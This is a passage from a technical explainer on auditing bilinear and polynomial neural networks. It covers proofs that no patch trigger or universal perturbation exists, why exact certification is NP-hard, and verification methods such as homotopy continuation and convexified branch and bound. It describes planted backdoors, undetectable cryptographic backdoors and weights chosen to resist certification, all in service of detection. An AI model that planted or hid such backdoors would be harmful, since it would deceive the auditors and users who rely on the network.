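The first term is the clean margin, which is all that a test on clean images measures. The second is the cross term, which depends on both the image and the pattern. For a given t, the vector Qt lists how much each pixel of the image helps or hinders the trigger. The third term is the trigger's own contribution, which is the same for every image. If the auditor limits the length of t to at most s, the third term's maximum is s² times the largest eigenvalue of the part of Q that covers the patch, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative.

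If the patch entries are zero in all clean data, the last two terms are zero on every clean input, so an attacker can change their coefficients without altering any clean output. An auditor can still read those coefficients directly from the weights. When the network has biases, the constant 1 at the front of the input also multiplies t in the cross term, which gives the trigger a second contribution that doesn't vary between images.

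Suppose Q is the diagonal matrix with entries −1, −1 and 4, and the clean inputs are all vectors of length at most 1 whose third entry is 0. The clean margin is −(x₁² + x₂²), which is never positive, so the target never scores higher than its rival on a clean input. A trigger then changes the third entry to t = 0.6. The cross term is zero because Q is diagonal, and the trigger term is 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. The margin becomes 1.44 − (x₁² + x₂²), which is at least 0.44, so the same trigger gives the target the higher score on every clean input. The auditor could have seen this danger from the third diagonal entry of Q, which is 4.

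If the 4 is replaced with 0.5 and t is at most 1, the trigger term can't exceed 0.5. A clean input of length 1 starts with a margin of −1, so its margin stays at or below −0.5 whatever the attacker puts in the third entry. Therefore, no pattern works on all clean inputs.

### One input can rule out a universal trigger

A single clean input that no allowed pattern can flip rules out every trigger that is supposed to work on all inputs. To test a clean image x₀, the auditor maximises the margin at x₀ + t over all allowed patterns t. If the maximum is zero or less, no allowed pattern flips x₀. When the length of t is limited, this is a trust region problem, which the auditor can solve exactly. With more than two classes, the auditor only needs to find one rival class whose score the target class never exceeds at x₀ + t for any allowed t.

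The patch also makes the harder case of a box manageable. A 3 by 3 pixel square in a greyscale image has only nine unknowns, within the range where Anstreicher and Puges could almost always close the gap between the semidefinite bound and the true maximum. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 676 positions for the square, so the auditor solves 676 small problems for each rival. The auditor may use different clean images for different positions.

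Sometimes each clean input can be flipped by some pattern, but no single pattern flips them all. For example, with the margin −x² + 2xt, |t| ≤ 1, and clean inputs x = 1 and x = −1, the pattern t = 0.8 flips the first input and t = −0.8 flips the second. But the two margins average −1 for every t, so they can't both be positive. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) uses the same kind of situation to explain why a verifier that treats each input separately can never prove that a shared perturbation is absent. In a bilinear layer, any weighted average of margins is, like each margin, a quadratic polynomial in t, so the auditor can find its maximum with the same tools.

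Suppose a finite list of clean inputs and one rival have no universal trigger. If the patch's part of Q has no positive eigenvalue and T is a ball or a box, some weighted average of the margins always proves this, because each margin is a concave function of t and the minimax theorem applies. With a positive eigenvalue, the averages can fail. For the margin −0.5x² + xt + t² and the same two inputs, x = −1 and x = 1, no single t flips both, but every weighted average is positive at t = 1 or t = −1. The auditor has to divide the patterns into two groups, using x = −1 to rule out every t from 0 to 1 and x = 1 to rule out every t from −1 to 0.

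Dividing up the patterns can require a lot of computation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) analyses how hard it is to decide whether a universal trigger exists in a ReLU network when each entry of the patch takes one of finitely many values. The problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above the class for checking robustness around a single input. Even a perfect robustness checker couldn't solve it with a polynomial number of calls, unless a widely believed separation between complexity classes fails. This result doesn't cover bilinear layers, but the trigger question for them has the same alternation, asking whether there is one pattern that works for all inputs.

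Wurm also warns against searching over continuous values when real pixels take only certain levels. A clean network can then appear to have a trigger at a value no pixel can take, such as ½ when only 0 and 1 are possible. This matters less for proofs that no trigger exists, because a proof that covers every value between 0 and 1 also covers the permitted ones.

### Triggers that work most of the time

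Ruling out a perfect trigger is a weak guarantee, because an attacker would be satisfied with a trigger that works on far fewer than 100% of inputs. In the example with 0.5 in the corner, the pattern t = 1 flips every clean input with x₁² + x₂² below 0.5, which is half of them if the inputs are spread evenly over the disc.

The choice of X makes this worse, because adding inputs to X weakens the guarantee, whereas more inputs usually strengthen one. A universal trigger must work on every input in X. An auditor who includes one strange image that no pattern can move to the target class can therefore prove that no universal trigger exists, even if some pattern works on all real photographs. To avoid this, the claim needs a success rate over a stated distribution of clean inputs.

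Checking inputs one at a time gives a simple bound. If 30% of inputs resist every allowed pattern, no trigger can succeed on more than 70%. The auditor can estimate the share of resistant inputs by sampling. If more than 1% of the distribution could be flipped, the probability that 300 random clean inputs would all resist every allowed pattern would be below 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. For one bilinear layer and a ball of patterns, each of the 300 checks is exact. But the bound can be far too pessimistic, because it assumes the attacker can use a different pattern for each input. In the example with inputs 1 and −1, the bound is 100%, but the true maximum success rate is 50%.

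Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, require a single stamp to work on several images. They fix the stamp's size, the target label and a success rate θ, and aim to show that no stamp of that size reaches θ at any one position. Their algorithm draws K random images. For each position, it lets the pixels under the stamp take any value and computes linear bounds on the network's outputs for each image. If the bounds show that the network can't assign the target label to one of the images, the algorithm rules out that position. Otherwise it combines the constraints from all K images and uses a solver to check whether any stamp satisfies them. If the solver can't rule out such a stamp, a separate optimisation looks for a real trigger.

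The statistical step uses the fact that a stamp with a success rate of at least θ flips all K images in a random batch with probability at least θᴷ. If such a stamp exists, the algorithm can prove at most a fraction 1 − θᴷ of batches safe, on average. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this limit is about 41%. Pham and Sun keep drawing batches until a sequential test decides whether the share that the algorithm can prove safe is above or below the limit. With error rates of 1%, one small ReLU network passed for the label 0 after 95 batches. This is the minimum possible with their settings, so the algorithm must have proved all 95 safe.

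The proof covers every stamp of the given size on the images in a batch, while the claim across images is statistical and applies to the distribution the batches came from. This suits the threat because the attacker chooses the stamp but usually not the image beneath it.

Pham and Sun tested 51 networks on MNIST digits with stamps of 3 by 3 pixels. Most of the networks were small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units, and they used ReLU or one of two smoother nonlinearities. For 455 of 510 pairs of network and target label, they proved that no stamp flips every eligible image among the first 100 in the test set. The proof does not rule out a stamp that flips all but one. They ran the full statistical method on six networks. At θ = 0.9 and K = 5, three of these passed for all ten labels and another passed for nine. The smallest ReLU network took about half an hour, and one with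 five layers of 50 units took nearly six hours. Lowering θ to 0.8 increased these times to almost an hour and more than nine hours.

To test the search for real triggers, Pham and Sun trained 45 more networks on poisoned data. The attack succeeded on at least 80% of eligible images in 33 of them, and the algorithm recovered the planted white square in all 33, in 50 seconds on average. It also found stamps with a success rate of at least 80% for two labels in a network trained on clean data, another case of natural triggers.

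Later work counts how many images a shared change can flip, rather than checking whether it flips them all. In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) compute a linear lower bound on each image's margin as a function of the shared change, then use an integer program to find the change that leaves the fewest images provably correct. The number of integer variables in the program depends on the number of images and classes but not on the size of the network.

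Zeng and colleagues also extend the result from a random sample to the whole distribution. The change that does the most damage across the distribution does not depend on the sample, so its effect on the sample is probably close to its overall effect. The certificate covers the worst change for the sample, which is at least as damaging on that sample. With 1,000 images and 95% confidence, their formula subtracts about four percentage points from the certified accuracy.

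These certificates cover only changes that stay within a limit at every pixel, so a small limit leaves out stamps, which change a few pixels completely. Banerjee and Singh tightened the bounds by optimising them jointly across images, which raised the proven worst-case accuracy by up to 16.5% on MNIST and 22% on small colour photographs. Their method doesn't scale to networks trained on ImageNet. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) added a search that splits the problem into cases when the first bound is too loose. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* describes a way to train networks so that such proofs succeed more often. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still call verification across several runs of a network "much underexplored" in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*.

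For a bilinear layer, an auditor could replace the linear bounds with the exact quadratic for each image. This removes one source of error, but the integer program then has quadratic constraints, which are generally harder to handle.

### Attacks outside the definition

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) defines a trigger as any input that passes a yes/no test of the attacker's choice, so the pixels that matter can differ from one image to the next. Pham and Sun exclude such general triggers, and point out that proving that none exist would be at least as hard as proving ordinary robustness, because an adversarial example is already a change tailored to one input.

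The simple count of inputs that resist every allowed pattern covers part of this case, because the pattern can depend on the image as long as the change stays within the patch. The count doesn't cover an attack that slightly warps the whole picture or adds a faint reflection.

Semantic triggers are harder to express mathematically. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes backdoors that respond to real objects in a scene, so the attacker doesn't have to edit the digital image. Liu and colleagues discuss a face recognition model that gives the wrong name whenever two particular people appear together, even in photographs unlike those used to plant the backdoor. Neither "a hat" nor "these two people" corresponds to a fixed set of pixel values. To prove that such a trigger is absent, the auditor would first need a mathematical description of all the images that contain it.

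The definition also requires a target. For a digit reader, the auditor can check all ten labels in turn, and Pham and Sun explain how to count any wrong label as a success for the attacker. This works because someone has listed the possible answers and knows which is right. When a layer feeds into a larger model, its output has many directions, and the harmful ones may not be labeled. A proof that no patch raises the output along one direction u does not limit how far a patch can raise it along another direction v, unless v is a positive multiple of u.

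## Stacked layers: the cost of exact search

A second bilinear layer multiplies the outputs of the first, so its terms contain up to four input entries, and a third layer's terms contain up to eight. The auditor still has an exact formula for the network. But with two or more layers, a short reduction shows that finding the formula's maximum is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly in every case.

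### A short formula with a long expansion

Consider a network with 256 inputs in which every layer has 256 products and 256 outputs. Each layer stores three 256 by 256 matrices, so three layers have 589,824 weights. Multiplying the layers out gives far more numbers. If we merge terms that differ only in the order of their factors, a general polynomial of degree D in n variables has as many coefficients as there are ways to choose D items from n + D. With 256 inputs, there are 33,153 coefficients after one layer, about 186 million after two and about 5 × 10^14 after three. At four bytes per number, the weights take up 2.4 megabytes, while the coefficients after three layers would take up about two petabytes.

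Looking up a single coefficient can also take a lot of computation. In the product (ax₁ + bx₂)(cx₁ + dx₂), the coefficient of x₁x₂ is ad + bc, which is how the small example at the start got its 5. In a product of n such sums over n variables, the coefficient of x₁x₂…xₙ is a sum of n! products of weights, called the permanent. A bilinear network can multiply n sums together in about log₂ n layers. Three layers give eight sums and 40,320 products of weights, which a computer adds up in an instant, but the number grows very quickly as the network gets deeper. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in November 2026 one of Anthropic's internal models proved Valiant's conjecture, and that the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof. It follows that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that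 grows only polynomially with n. Running a deep network on an input takes little computation, but no general method of this kind computes its coefficients from its weights comparably fast.

Even a full list of coefficients wouldn't reveal the maximum. Take a layer with one input that computes 2x² − 1, and apply it three times:

128x⁸ − 256x⁶ + 160x⁴ − 32x² + 1

Between −1 and 1, this polynomial reaches 1 at five points and −1 at four. With ten layers, the polynomial has 513 peaks, whereas a single quadratic has one turning point. If ten inputs each pass through their own copy of the three layers and the network adds the results, the box has 5^10 peaks, nearly ten million. Extra terms can make one peak slightly higher than the rest, and a search that climbs from a random starting point will usually stop at a lower one.

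### A two-layer network that solves a puzzle

The partition problem asks whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. *Sum of Squares Basis Pursuit with Linear and Second Order Cone Programming* (2015) calls it arguably the simplest NP-complete problem to state, and turns it into a polynomial. For integers a₁, …, aₙ, let

p(x) = (a·x)² + (x₁² − 1)² + … + (xₙ² − 1)²

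Every term is a square, so p(x) is zero only when every term is zero. The terms on the right are zero only when each xᵢ is 1 or −1, which assigns each aᵢ to one of two groups. Then a·x is the difference between the two groups' sums. So p reaches zero exactly when the integers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

Two bilinear layers with a constant input compute p. The first layer computes n + 1 products: a·x times the constant 1, and (xᵢ − 1)(xᵢ + 1) = xᵢ² − 1 for each i. The second layer squares these products and adds the squares.

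For a = (1, 2, 3), the input (1, 1, −1) gives a·x = 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 and p = 0. For a = (1, 2, 4), the total is 7, which is odd, so the numbers can't be split into two groups with equal sums. Among inputs whose entries are all 1 or −1, the lowest p is 1, at (1, 1, −1), where a·x = 1 + 2 − 4 = −1. Other real inputs give lower values, but the minimum is about 0.143, near (1.03, 1.06, −0.82). The claim "this output is never zero" is therefore false for the first network and true for the second.

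Here an odd total settled the matter at once. It won't always: 3, 3, 3 and 5 add up to 14, and no group of them adds up to 7. A list of n integers has 2^(n−1) possible splits, and a method that quickly decided whether any two-layer network can output zero would also solve every partition problem quickly. The auditor wants to prove the negative answer, which makes certifying "this output is never zero" coNP-hard at depth two. (The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short, easily checked proofs.)

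This affects whether short certificates exist, as well as how hard they are to find. A claimed split is easy to check by adding up the two groups. If every list without a split also had a short, quickly checkable proof, then NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. If they are right, there are two-layer networks for which the auditor's claim is true but has no such proof.

Bounding the inputs doesn't help, because every zero of p has entries of ±1 and so lies in the box from −1 to 1 and in the ball of radius √n. But an attacker can choose the two groups first and then pick integers that balance, and so knows from the start which input drives the output to zero.

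The same construction works for thresholds. Multiplying the terms (xᵢ² − 1)² by a large number N increases the penalty for moving away from ±1. With N = 100, the minimum for (1, 2, 4) rises from 0.143 to about 0.95, while the minimum for (1, 2, 3) stays at zero. A feature equal to ½ minus this output therefore exceeds zero at some input for (1, 2, 3), the list that splits evenly, but never for (1, 2, 4). *Sums of Separable and Quadratic Polynomials* (2021) uses a factor of this kind in a formal proof that partition reduces to a question about degree-4 polynomials of this form.

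### Small weights and sparse interactions

A fair objection to this argument is that partition is hard only when the integers are enormous. With 256 integers below 1,000, a program can solve it almost immediately by listing every sum it can reach, at most 256,000 of them. Real networks store each weight in 16 or 32 bits, which is too few to hold the integers that make partition hard.

Max-cut closes this gap, because it is hard without any large numbers. *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* (2020) encodes it in quadratic equations with small coefficients. Let xᵢ = 1 or −1 say which group node i belongs to. The expression (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 is then 1 if the edge between i and j crosses from one group to the other, and 0 if it doesn't. Add this up over all edges, subtract a target k, and call the result q. The polynomial

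q(x)² + (x₁² − 1)² + … + (xₙ² − 1)²

reaches zero exactly when some division of the graph cuts k edges. For a triangle it reaches zero at k = 2 but not at k = 3. A first bilinear layer computes q and the terms xᵢ² − 1, a second squares and adds them, and no weight needs to be larger than the number of edges. So certifying two-layer networks stays hard when all the weights are small.

Sparsity does not always make exact search easy either. *Treewidth and the complexity of box-constrained quadratic programs* (2026) proves that minimising a degree-4 polynomial over a box remains hard, again without large numbers, even when each input interacts only with its two neighbours in a chain. The proof starts from a variant of the partition problem in which the two groups must have equal products.

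NP-hardness doesn't mean that an exact search has to try nearly every combination. Many published lower bounds of that sort assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the hypothesis, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI checked its proof in Lean, and that the new algorithm takes less than exponential but more than polynomial time, which leaves open whether P equals NP. The reductions above still hold, but one common reason for believing that the worst cases take exponential time is gone.

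### Every output direction at once

A single layer also becomes hard if the auditor doesn't fix the output direction in advance. An auditor who can't list the harmful directions might ask for a bound on all of them: how long can the output vector get when the input has length 1? For a layer without biases, the answer is the largest value of

Σ A_kij u_k x_i x_j

over all vectors u and x of length 1, where A is the symmetrised weight tensor. This is the tensor's spectral norm. For any one u, the problem is the eigenvalue calculation for one layer. The difficulty comes from searching over u as well.

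The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which standard software finds quickly. Hillar and Lim (2013), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, prove that computing the spectral norm is NP-hard for arrays with three indices, even when no reordering of the indices changes the array. A bilinear layer with enough products can have any array with this symmetry as its weight tensor, so the result applies to single layers. They also show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a polynomial whose terms all have degree 4 is ever negative. Margins of two-layer networks without biases are polynomials of this kind.

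These theorems concern exact answers and imply much less about approximate ones. Hillar and Lim proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can always approximate the spectral norm to within a relative error of about 1/(2N²), where N is the size of the input. For N = 1,000, that is one part in two million. An auditor would usually be content with an error of 1%, which their theorem doesn't rule out. But the best proven guarantee for a fast method was far weaker, according to Hu, Jiang and Li (2023) in *Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm*. It ensures only a fraction of the true value, and that fraction shrinks roughly like √(ln ℓ / ℓ) as ℓ, the smallest of the three dimensions, grows.

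Hu and colleagues also found an exception. If ℓ is fixed, the spectral norm can be computed in polynomial time, however large the other two dimensions are. In a bilinear layer, ℓ could be the number of outputs, such as the ten scores of a digit classifier. But the underlying algorithm is too slow to use in practice. It needs about p^(q²) steps for q quadratic equations in p unknowns, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Ten outputs and 256 inputs give 12 equations in 523 unknowns, not counting one constraint on total length. With a constant of 1, that is 523^144, or about 10^391 steps.

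Hu and colleagues' practical method places a grid on the sphere of directions. With two outputs, an auditor could try 360 directions one degree apart and solve an eigenvalue problem for each. The best direction lies within half a degree of one of them, so the largest value found is at least cos 0.5°, or 99.996%, of the true maximum. Dividing the largest value found by that fraction gives a sound upper bound on the maximum. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of outputs. They ran the method on tensors whose smallest dimension was at most 6 and whose other two were at least 50.

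### Constructed networks and trained ones

The tensors in hardness proofs encode puzzles, such as colouring a graph. To turn the colouring of a four-node graph into a tensor problem, Hillar and Lim write 35 quadratic equations in 35 unknowns, whose solutions are the possible colourings. There is no reason to expect training on photographs to produce tensors like these, so an algorithm that fails on them may still do well on trained weights.

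The three-layer house-number network of Dooms and colleagues offers some hope. Their decomposition could discard about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy, and the last layer's effective input dimension was about 13 out of 256. If the margins depended on only 13 combinations of inputs and the earlier layers were exactly linear, the auditor would again have a small one-layer problem. But the discarded parts are small but not zero, and accuracy on a test set doesn't measure their worst-case effect.

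A theorem that trained multilinear networks are typically easy to certify would need a more precise description of what training produces than anyone has. It also wouldn't cover the case that worries an auditor most, where an attacker chooses the weights and may look for ones that are hard to certify. Such weights can keep a sound verifier from reaching an answer, but they can't make it approve a network with a hidden trigger. An auditor can therefore refuse any network whose proof doesn't finish, though this will also exclude some networks that have no trigger.

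Cryptography sets a different kind of limit on detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer of certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects, even with full access to the weights. The full-access proofs cover two types of model with random features, one of them a ReLU network, and do not extend to multilinear networks.

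### The distance to the decision boundary

Hardness results don't show how much work an auditor must do for a particular network. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) measure that work in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, where the task is to find how far an image can move before the classifier's answer changes. Their networks raise each hidden unit to a fixed power. When the power is 2, each layer is a bilinear layer with L = R.

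Let m(x) be the margin of the current class over one rival, and let ξ be the test point. The decision boundary between the two classes is the set where m(x) = 0. At the boundary point nearest to ξ, the straight line back to ξ must meet the boundary at a right angle, since otherwise a small step along the boundary would bring the point closer. This gives n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns, the entries of x and a multiplier λ:

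x − ξ + λ∇m(x) = 0 and m(x) = 0

Here ∇m(x) is the vector of slopes of m. The solutions, called critical points, include the nearest boundary point, but also farthest points and others that are neither.

The auditor can treat each rival class separately and take the smallest distance to a tie. This distance is correct even if a third class is already ahead at some of the ties, because the straight line from ξ to any such tie crosses a nearer tie with the third class.

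The boundary's Euclidean distance degree is the number of critical points for a typical ξ, counting complex solutions. The degree is four for an ellipse and two for a circle. In the one-layer example starting from (−1, 2), the boundary consists of two lines through the origin. Each line contributes one critical point, and both points lie at distance √3, the same distance we certified using the S-lemma.

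For a typical network with one squaring layer, n inputs and h hidden units, the count is 2m, where m is now the smaller of n and h. It grows only in proportion to the width, which fits with the fact that one layer is easy. For a deeper network of degree D whose hidden layers all have at least n units, the count is

D × (1 + (D − 1) + (D − 1)² + … + (D − 1)^(n−1))

With ten inputs and two layers, D is 4 and the sum in brackets is (3^10 − 1)/2 = 29,524, so a polynomial with only 1,001 coefficients has 118,096 critical points.

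| Squaring layers | Degree | Coefficients, 10 inputs | Critical points, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,001 | 118,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 43,758 | 376,633,664 |

For a two-layer network that reads images of 28 by 28 pixels, the formula gives about 2 × 10^374.

Narrower layers reduce the number of critical points. For a network with three inputs and two squaring layers, the first with three units, Alexandr and colleagues find 52 critical points if the second layer has three units, 36 if it has two and 12 if it has one. With five inputs, narrowing the second layer from five units to three lowers the count from 484 to 260. They say that finding the exact count for deep networks in general is an open problem.

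The case with one unit is easy because everything after the bottleneck depends on a single number, which is a quadratic function of the input. An auditor can use the one-layer method to find the smallest and largest values of that quadratic on a ball, then maximise a polynomial in one variable over the interval between them. This is exact and fast at any moderate depth, but few useful classifiers could compress an image into one number.

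Training can also push a network towards a simpler boundary. Alexandr and colleagues trained a small quadratic network on XOR, a standard toy problem with two inputs, and added a penalty that favours boundaries made of straight lines. The count fell from four to two. They propose using such penalties to reduce the computation needed for verification, with some loss of flexibility.

### Following every solution

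Alexandr and colleagues find the critical points with homotopy continuation. This method starts from equations with known solutions and gradually changes them into the equations of interest, following each solution as it moves. For example, to solve x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0, it can start from x³ = 1, whose three roots are known. As the coefficients change, the roots move to 2, 1 + √3i and 1 − √3i. At each small step, the program estimates a root's next position and corrects the estimate with Newton's method. With probability one, a random complex number in the intermediate equations keeps the paths from colliding.

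Only real solutions correspond to inputs, but the method must also follow the complex ones. As the equations change, real solutions can merge and become complex, and complex ones can become real, so a program that followed only real solutions could lose the needed solution. The number of real solutions also depends on the test point. For one hyperbola in the paper, the origin has two real and two complex critical points, while the point (10, 0) has four real ones.

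Most of this work produces non-real solutions, which the auditor then discards. Alexandr and colleagues prove that for random networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, the average number of real critical points grows at most like the square root of the complex count as the degree rises. With one input and degree 8, about 2.1 of the 8 complex critical points are real on average. They leave the real count for deep networks open, and their method follows every path no matter how many solutions are real.

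A certificate of this kind depends on a complete list of solutions. If the program loses the path to the nearest boundary point, it will report too large a distance and may certify an image that isn't safe. The formulas offer some protection, because if a network should have 118,096 critical points and the program finds that many different ones, none is missing. This check is less useful for deep networks with narrow layers, because nobody knows their exact number of critical points in advance. It also takes much longer than checking an identity between polynomials, which a second auditor can do by multiplying out.

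Alexandr and colleagues tested the method on small networks with eight inputs and hidden layers of 6 or 10 units. In 80 of the 160 test cases, they had trained the network to misclassify a chosen point just inside the permitted distance. A sound verifier must not certify these cases, and theirs certified none of them. Each case took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds on average when the units squared their inputs, and about a hundred times longer, 4 to 6 seconds, when they cubed them. Alexandr and colleagues call scaling to substantially larger networks a central challenge.

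The result gives the exact distance over which one test image keeps its label, and it applies only to that image. The solutions for one image can serve as the starting solutions for another, but the program still has to follow as many paths as before.

An auditor can sometimes rule out a universal trigger with a single clean image, if no allowed pattern can flip it. If the trigger must fit in a 3 by 3 pixel square and the auditor limits its length, only nine unknowns remain, because the rest of the image is fixed. The formula then gives at most 39,364 critical points for a two-layer network (degree 4) and about 54 million for a three-layer network (degree 8). The square has 676 possible positions in a 28 by 28 image, so covering them all means following up to 27 million paths for each rival class with two layers, and up to 36 billion with three.

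## Sound bounds for deeper networks: splitting the input set and sums of squares

An auditor can prove that a feature stays below 5 by proving any upper bound below 5, such as 4.7, even if the true maximum is 3. This helps with networks of two or more layers, where finding the exact maximum is NP-hard. Researchers prove such bounds in two main ways. Branch and bound cuts the input set into pieces and computes a rough bound on the feature over each piece. The sum-of-squares method looks for an algebraic identity that proves the bound on the whole set at once.

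### Interval arithmetic

The quickest bound comes from carrying ranges of values through the network instead of single values. The upper end of a weighted sum uses each input's upper end where the weight is positive and its lower end where the weight is negative. For a product ab, with a between a₋ and a₊ and b between b₋ and b₊, the result lies between the smallest and the largest of

a₋b₋, a₋b₊, a₊b₋ and a₊b₊

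When x is between −1 and 1, both factors of (1 + x)(1 − x) lie between 0 and 2, so the rule gives an upper bound of 4. The true maximum is 1, because one factor shrinks whenever the other grows. The rule would be exact for (1 + x)(1 − y), which reaches 4 at x = 1 and y = −1. Intervals therefore bound the multilinear map with its two copies of the input varying separately, although the network always uses the same input for both.

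The excess grows quickly with depth. Applying 2x² − 1 three times to a number between −1 and 1 gives a number between −1 and 1. If we compute x² as x times x, interval arithmetic gives a range of −3 to 1 after the first layer, −7 to 17 after the second and −239 to 577 after the third. Treating squares as a special case removes the excess in this example, but most products in a trained bilinear layer have two different factors.

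### Making the margin convex

Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, presented the first verifier for polynomial networks and built it around a tighter bound. Let g be the margin of the correct class over a rival. The auditor wants to prove that g stays positive on a box where each input xᵢ runs from lᵢ to uᵢ. Searching for the minimum of g directly can end in a local dip that isn't the lowest point. A convex function, which curves upwards in every direction like a bowl, doesn't have this problem. So they add a term that makes the margin convex:

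g_α(x) = g(x) + α Σ (xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ)

Inside the box, each product in the sum is zero or negative, so g_α is never larger than g, and its minimum is a sound lower bound for the margin. The added term increases the curvature by 2α in every direction. If α is at least half the size of the most negative curvature of g, then g_α is convex and simple descent finds its minimum.

We can try this on x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − 2x₂², whose maximum is 3 on the box from −1 to 1. Finding an upper bound for it means finding a lower bound for its negative, whose most negative curvature is −4. So α is 2, and

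g_α(x) = (x₁ − 2x₂)² − 4

This is never below −4, so the polynomial never exceeds 4. Interval arithmetic on its three terms gives a bound of 7. Using a separate α for each input, here 3 and 0, turns g_α into 2(x₁ − x₂)² − 3 and gives a bound of exactly 3. The semidefinite relaxation produced the same certificate for a single layer.

If the bound isn't good enough, the auditor cuts the box in two and bounds each half. Halving the range of x₂ lowers the bound from 4 to 3.25, and halving it again lowers the bound to 3.0625. The excess over the true maximum falls to a quarter each time, because the gap between g and g_α is at most α/4 times the sum of the squared side lengths. Four strips are enough to prove that the polynomial stays below 3.1. Interval arithmetic needs about 80, because its excess shrinks only in proportion to the width of the strips.

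The full algorithm repeats this step. It takes the piece with the lowest bound, halves its longest side and runs two descents on each half. The descent on g searches for an input with a negative margin, which would be a real adversarial example and would end the search. The descent on g_α gives the lower bound, and if that bound is positive, the algorithm discards the piece. The claim is proved when no pieces remain. The method is complete in principle, because small enough pieces make the gap arbitrarily small.

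### Finding the curvature from the factored weights

A function's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, describes its curvature, and the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the most negative curvature. The Hessian is constant for a single bilinear layer, but at higher degrees it changes from point to point, so the auditor needs a lower bound on that eigenvalue that holds throughout the box.

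The networks of Abad Rocamora and colleagues multiply a running vector by a new weighted sum of the inputs at each step:

x⁽ⁿ⁾ = (Wₙᵀz + 1) ⊙ x⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

Here z is the input, so the degree rises by one at each step instead of doubling. The Hessian after each step depends on the weights and on the values, slopes and Hessian before it. Interval arithmetic on these formulas gives a range for every entry of the Hessian. The midpoints of these ranges form a matrix. Subtracting from each diagonal entry half the total width of the ranges in its row gives a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is no higher than that of any Hessian in the box.

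For colour images of 96 by 96 pixels, this matrix would have 764 million entries, and the method never builds it. Because the weights are factored, the matrix is a combination of products of pairs of vectors. Multiplying it by a vector therefore takes a number of steps proportional to the product of the degree, the number of inputs and the number of hidden units. The power method repeats this multiplication to estimate the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, and α is half of it.

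Two numerical errors make the bound look better than it is. The power method approaches the eigenvalue from below, so stopping early gives an α that is slightly too small. A variant in the same paper avoids the power method by computing a separate α for each input from sums along the rows of the Hessian's ranges. The descent on g_α also stops slightly above the true minimum. To correct for this, the auditor can take the tangent plane at the final point and compute its minimum over the box, which is a true lower bound because a convex function never lies below its tangents.

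The paper's appendix also derives the slopes and Hessian for one polynomial network stacked on another, the case needed for stacked bilinear layers.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. For every image that a network classified correctly, they tried to prove that no change of up to ε per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter the network's answer.

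They first compared their method with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that can solve quadratic problems exactly. On a second-degree network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with ε = 1/255, both methods verified 277 images and found successful attacks on the other 183. Their method took about 1 second per image, while Gurobi took 250. On the 96 by 96 images, Gurobi ran out of memory because it needs the full matrix of coefficients. Gurobi did better on handwritten digits with ε = 0.06, where it resolved every image and the new method ran out of time on 16.

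The gap between proofs and attacks widened at degree four. For a fourth-degree CIFAR-10 network with 62.6% accuracy, they verified 45.5% of images at ε = 1/255, and attacks put the upper limit for any method at 46.7%. At 2/255 they verified 16.5% against an upper limit of 30.5%, leaving 14% of images with neither a proof nor a successful attack. Replacing the convex bound with interval arithmetic verified 0% in every setting tested. DeepT-Fast, a tool that tracks some of the dependence between values, verified 0.5% at 2/255.

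At degree eight, which is also the degree of three bilinear layers, the method almost stopped working. One eighth-degree digit classifier had 96.7% accuracy and resisted attack on 91.6% of images, but the method verified only 0.6%. Having an explicit polynomial was no advantage here, since the paper quotes a verified share of 73.5% for β-CROWN, a leading ReLU verifier, on a ReLU network with about as many weights. The paper states that its method does not scale to high degrees and attributes this to interval errors that accumulate from layer to layer.

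With thousands of inputs, splitting can't make up for a poor first bound, so in practice the method succeeds when that bound is already almost good enough. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so at ε = 2/255 the gap between g and g_α can be as large as 0.19α. Halving one side of the box reduces this maximum by one part in 4,096, so halving the maximum requires halving 2,048 sides, which produces 2^2048 pieces.

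### Linear bounds and splits inside the network

Later verifiers keep more of the connection between the two factors of a product. If a is at least a₋ and b is at most b₊, then (a − a₋)(b₊ − b) can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

ab ≤ b₊a + a₋b − a₋b₊

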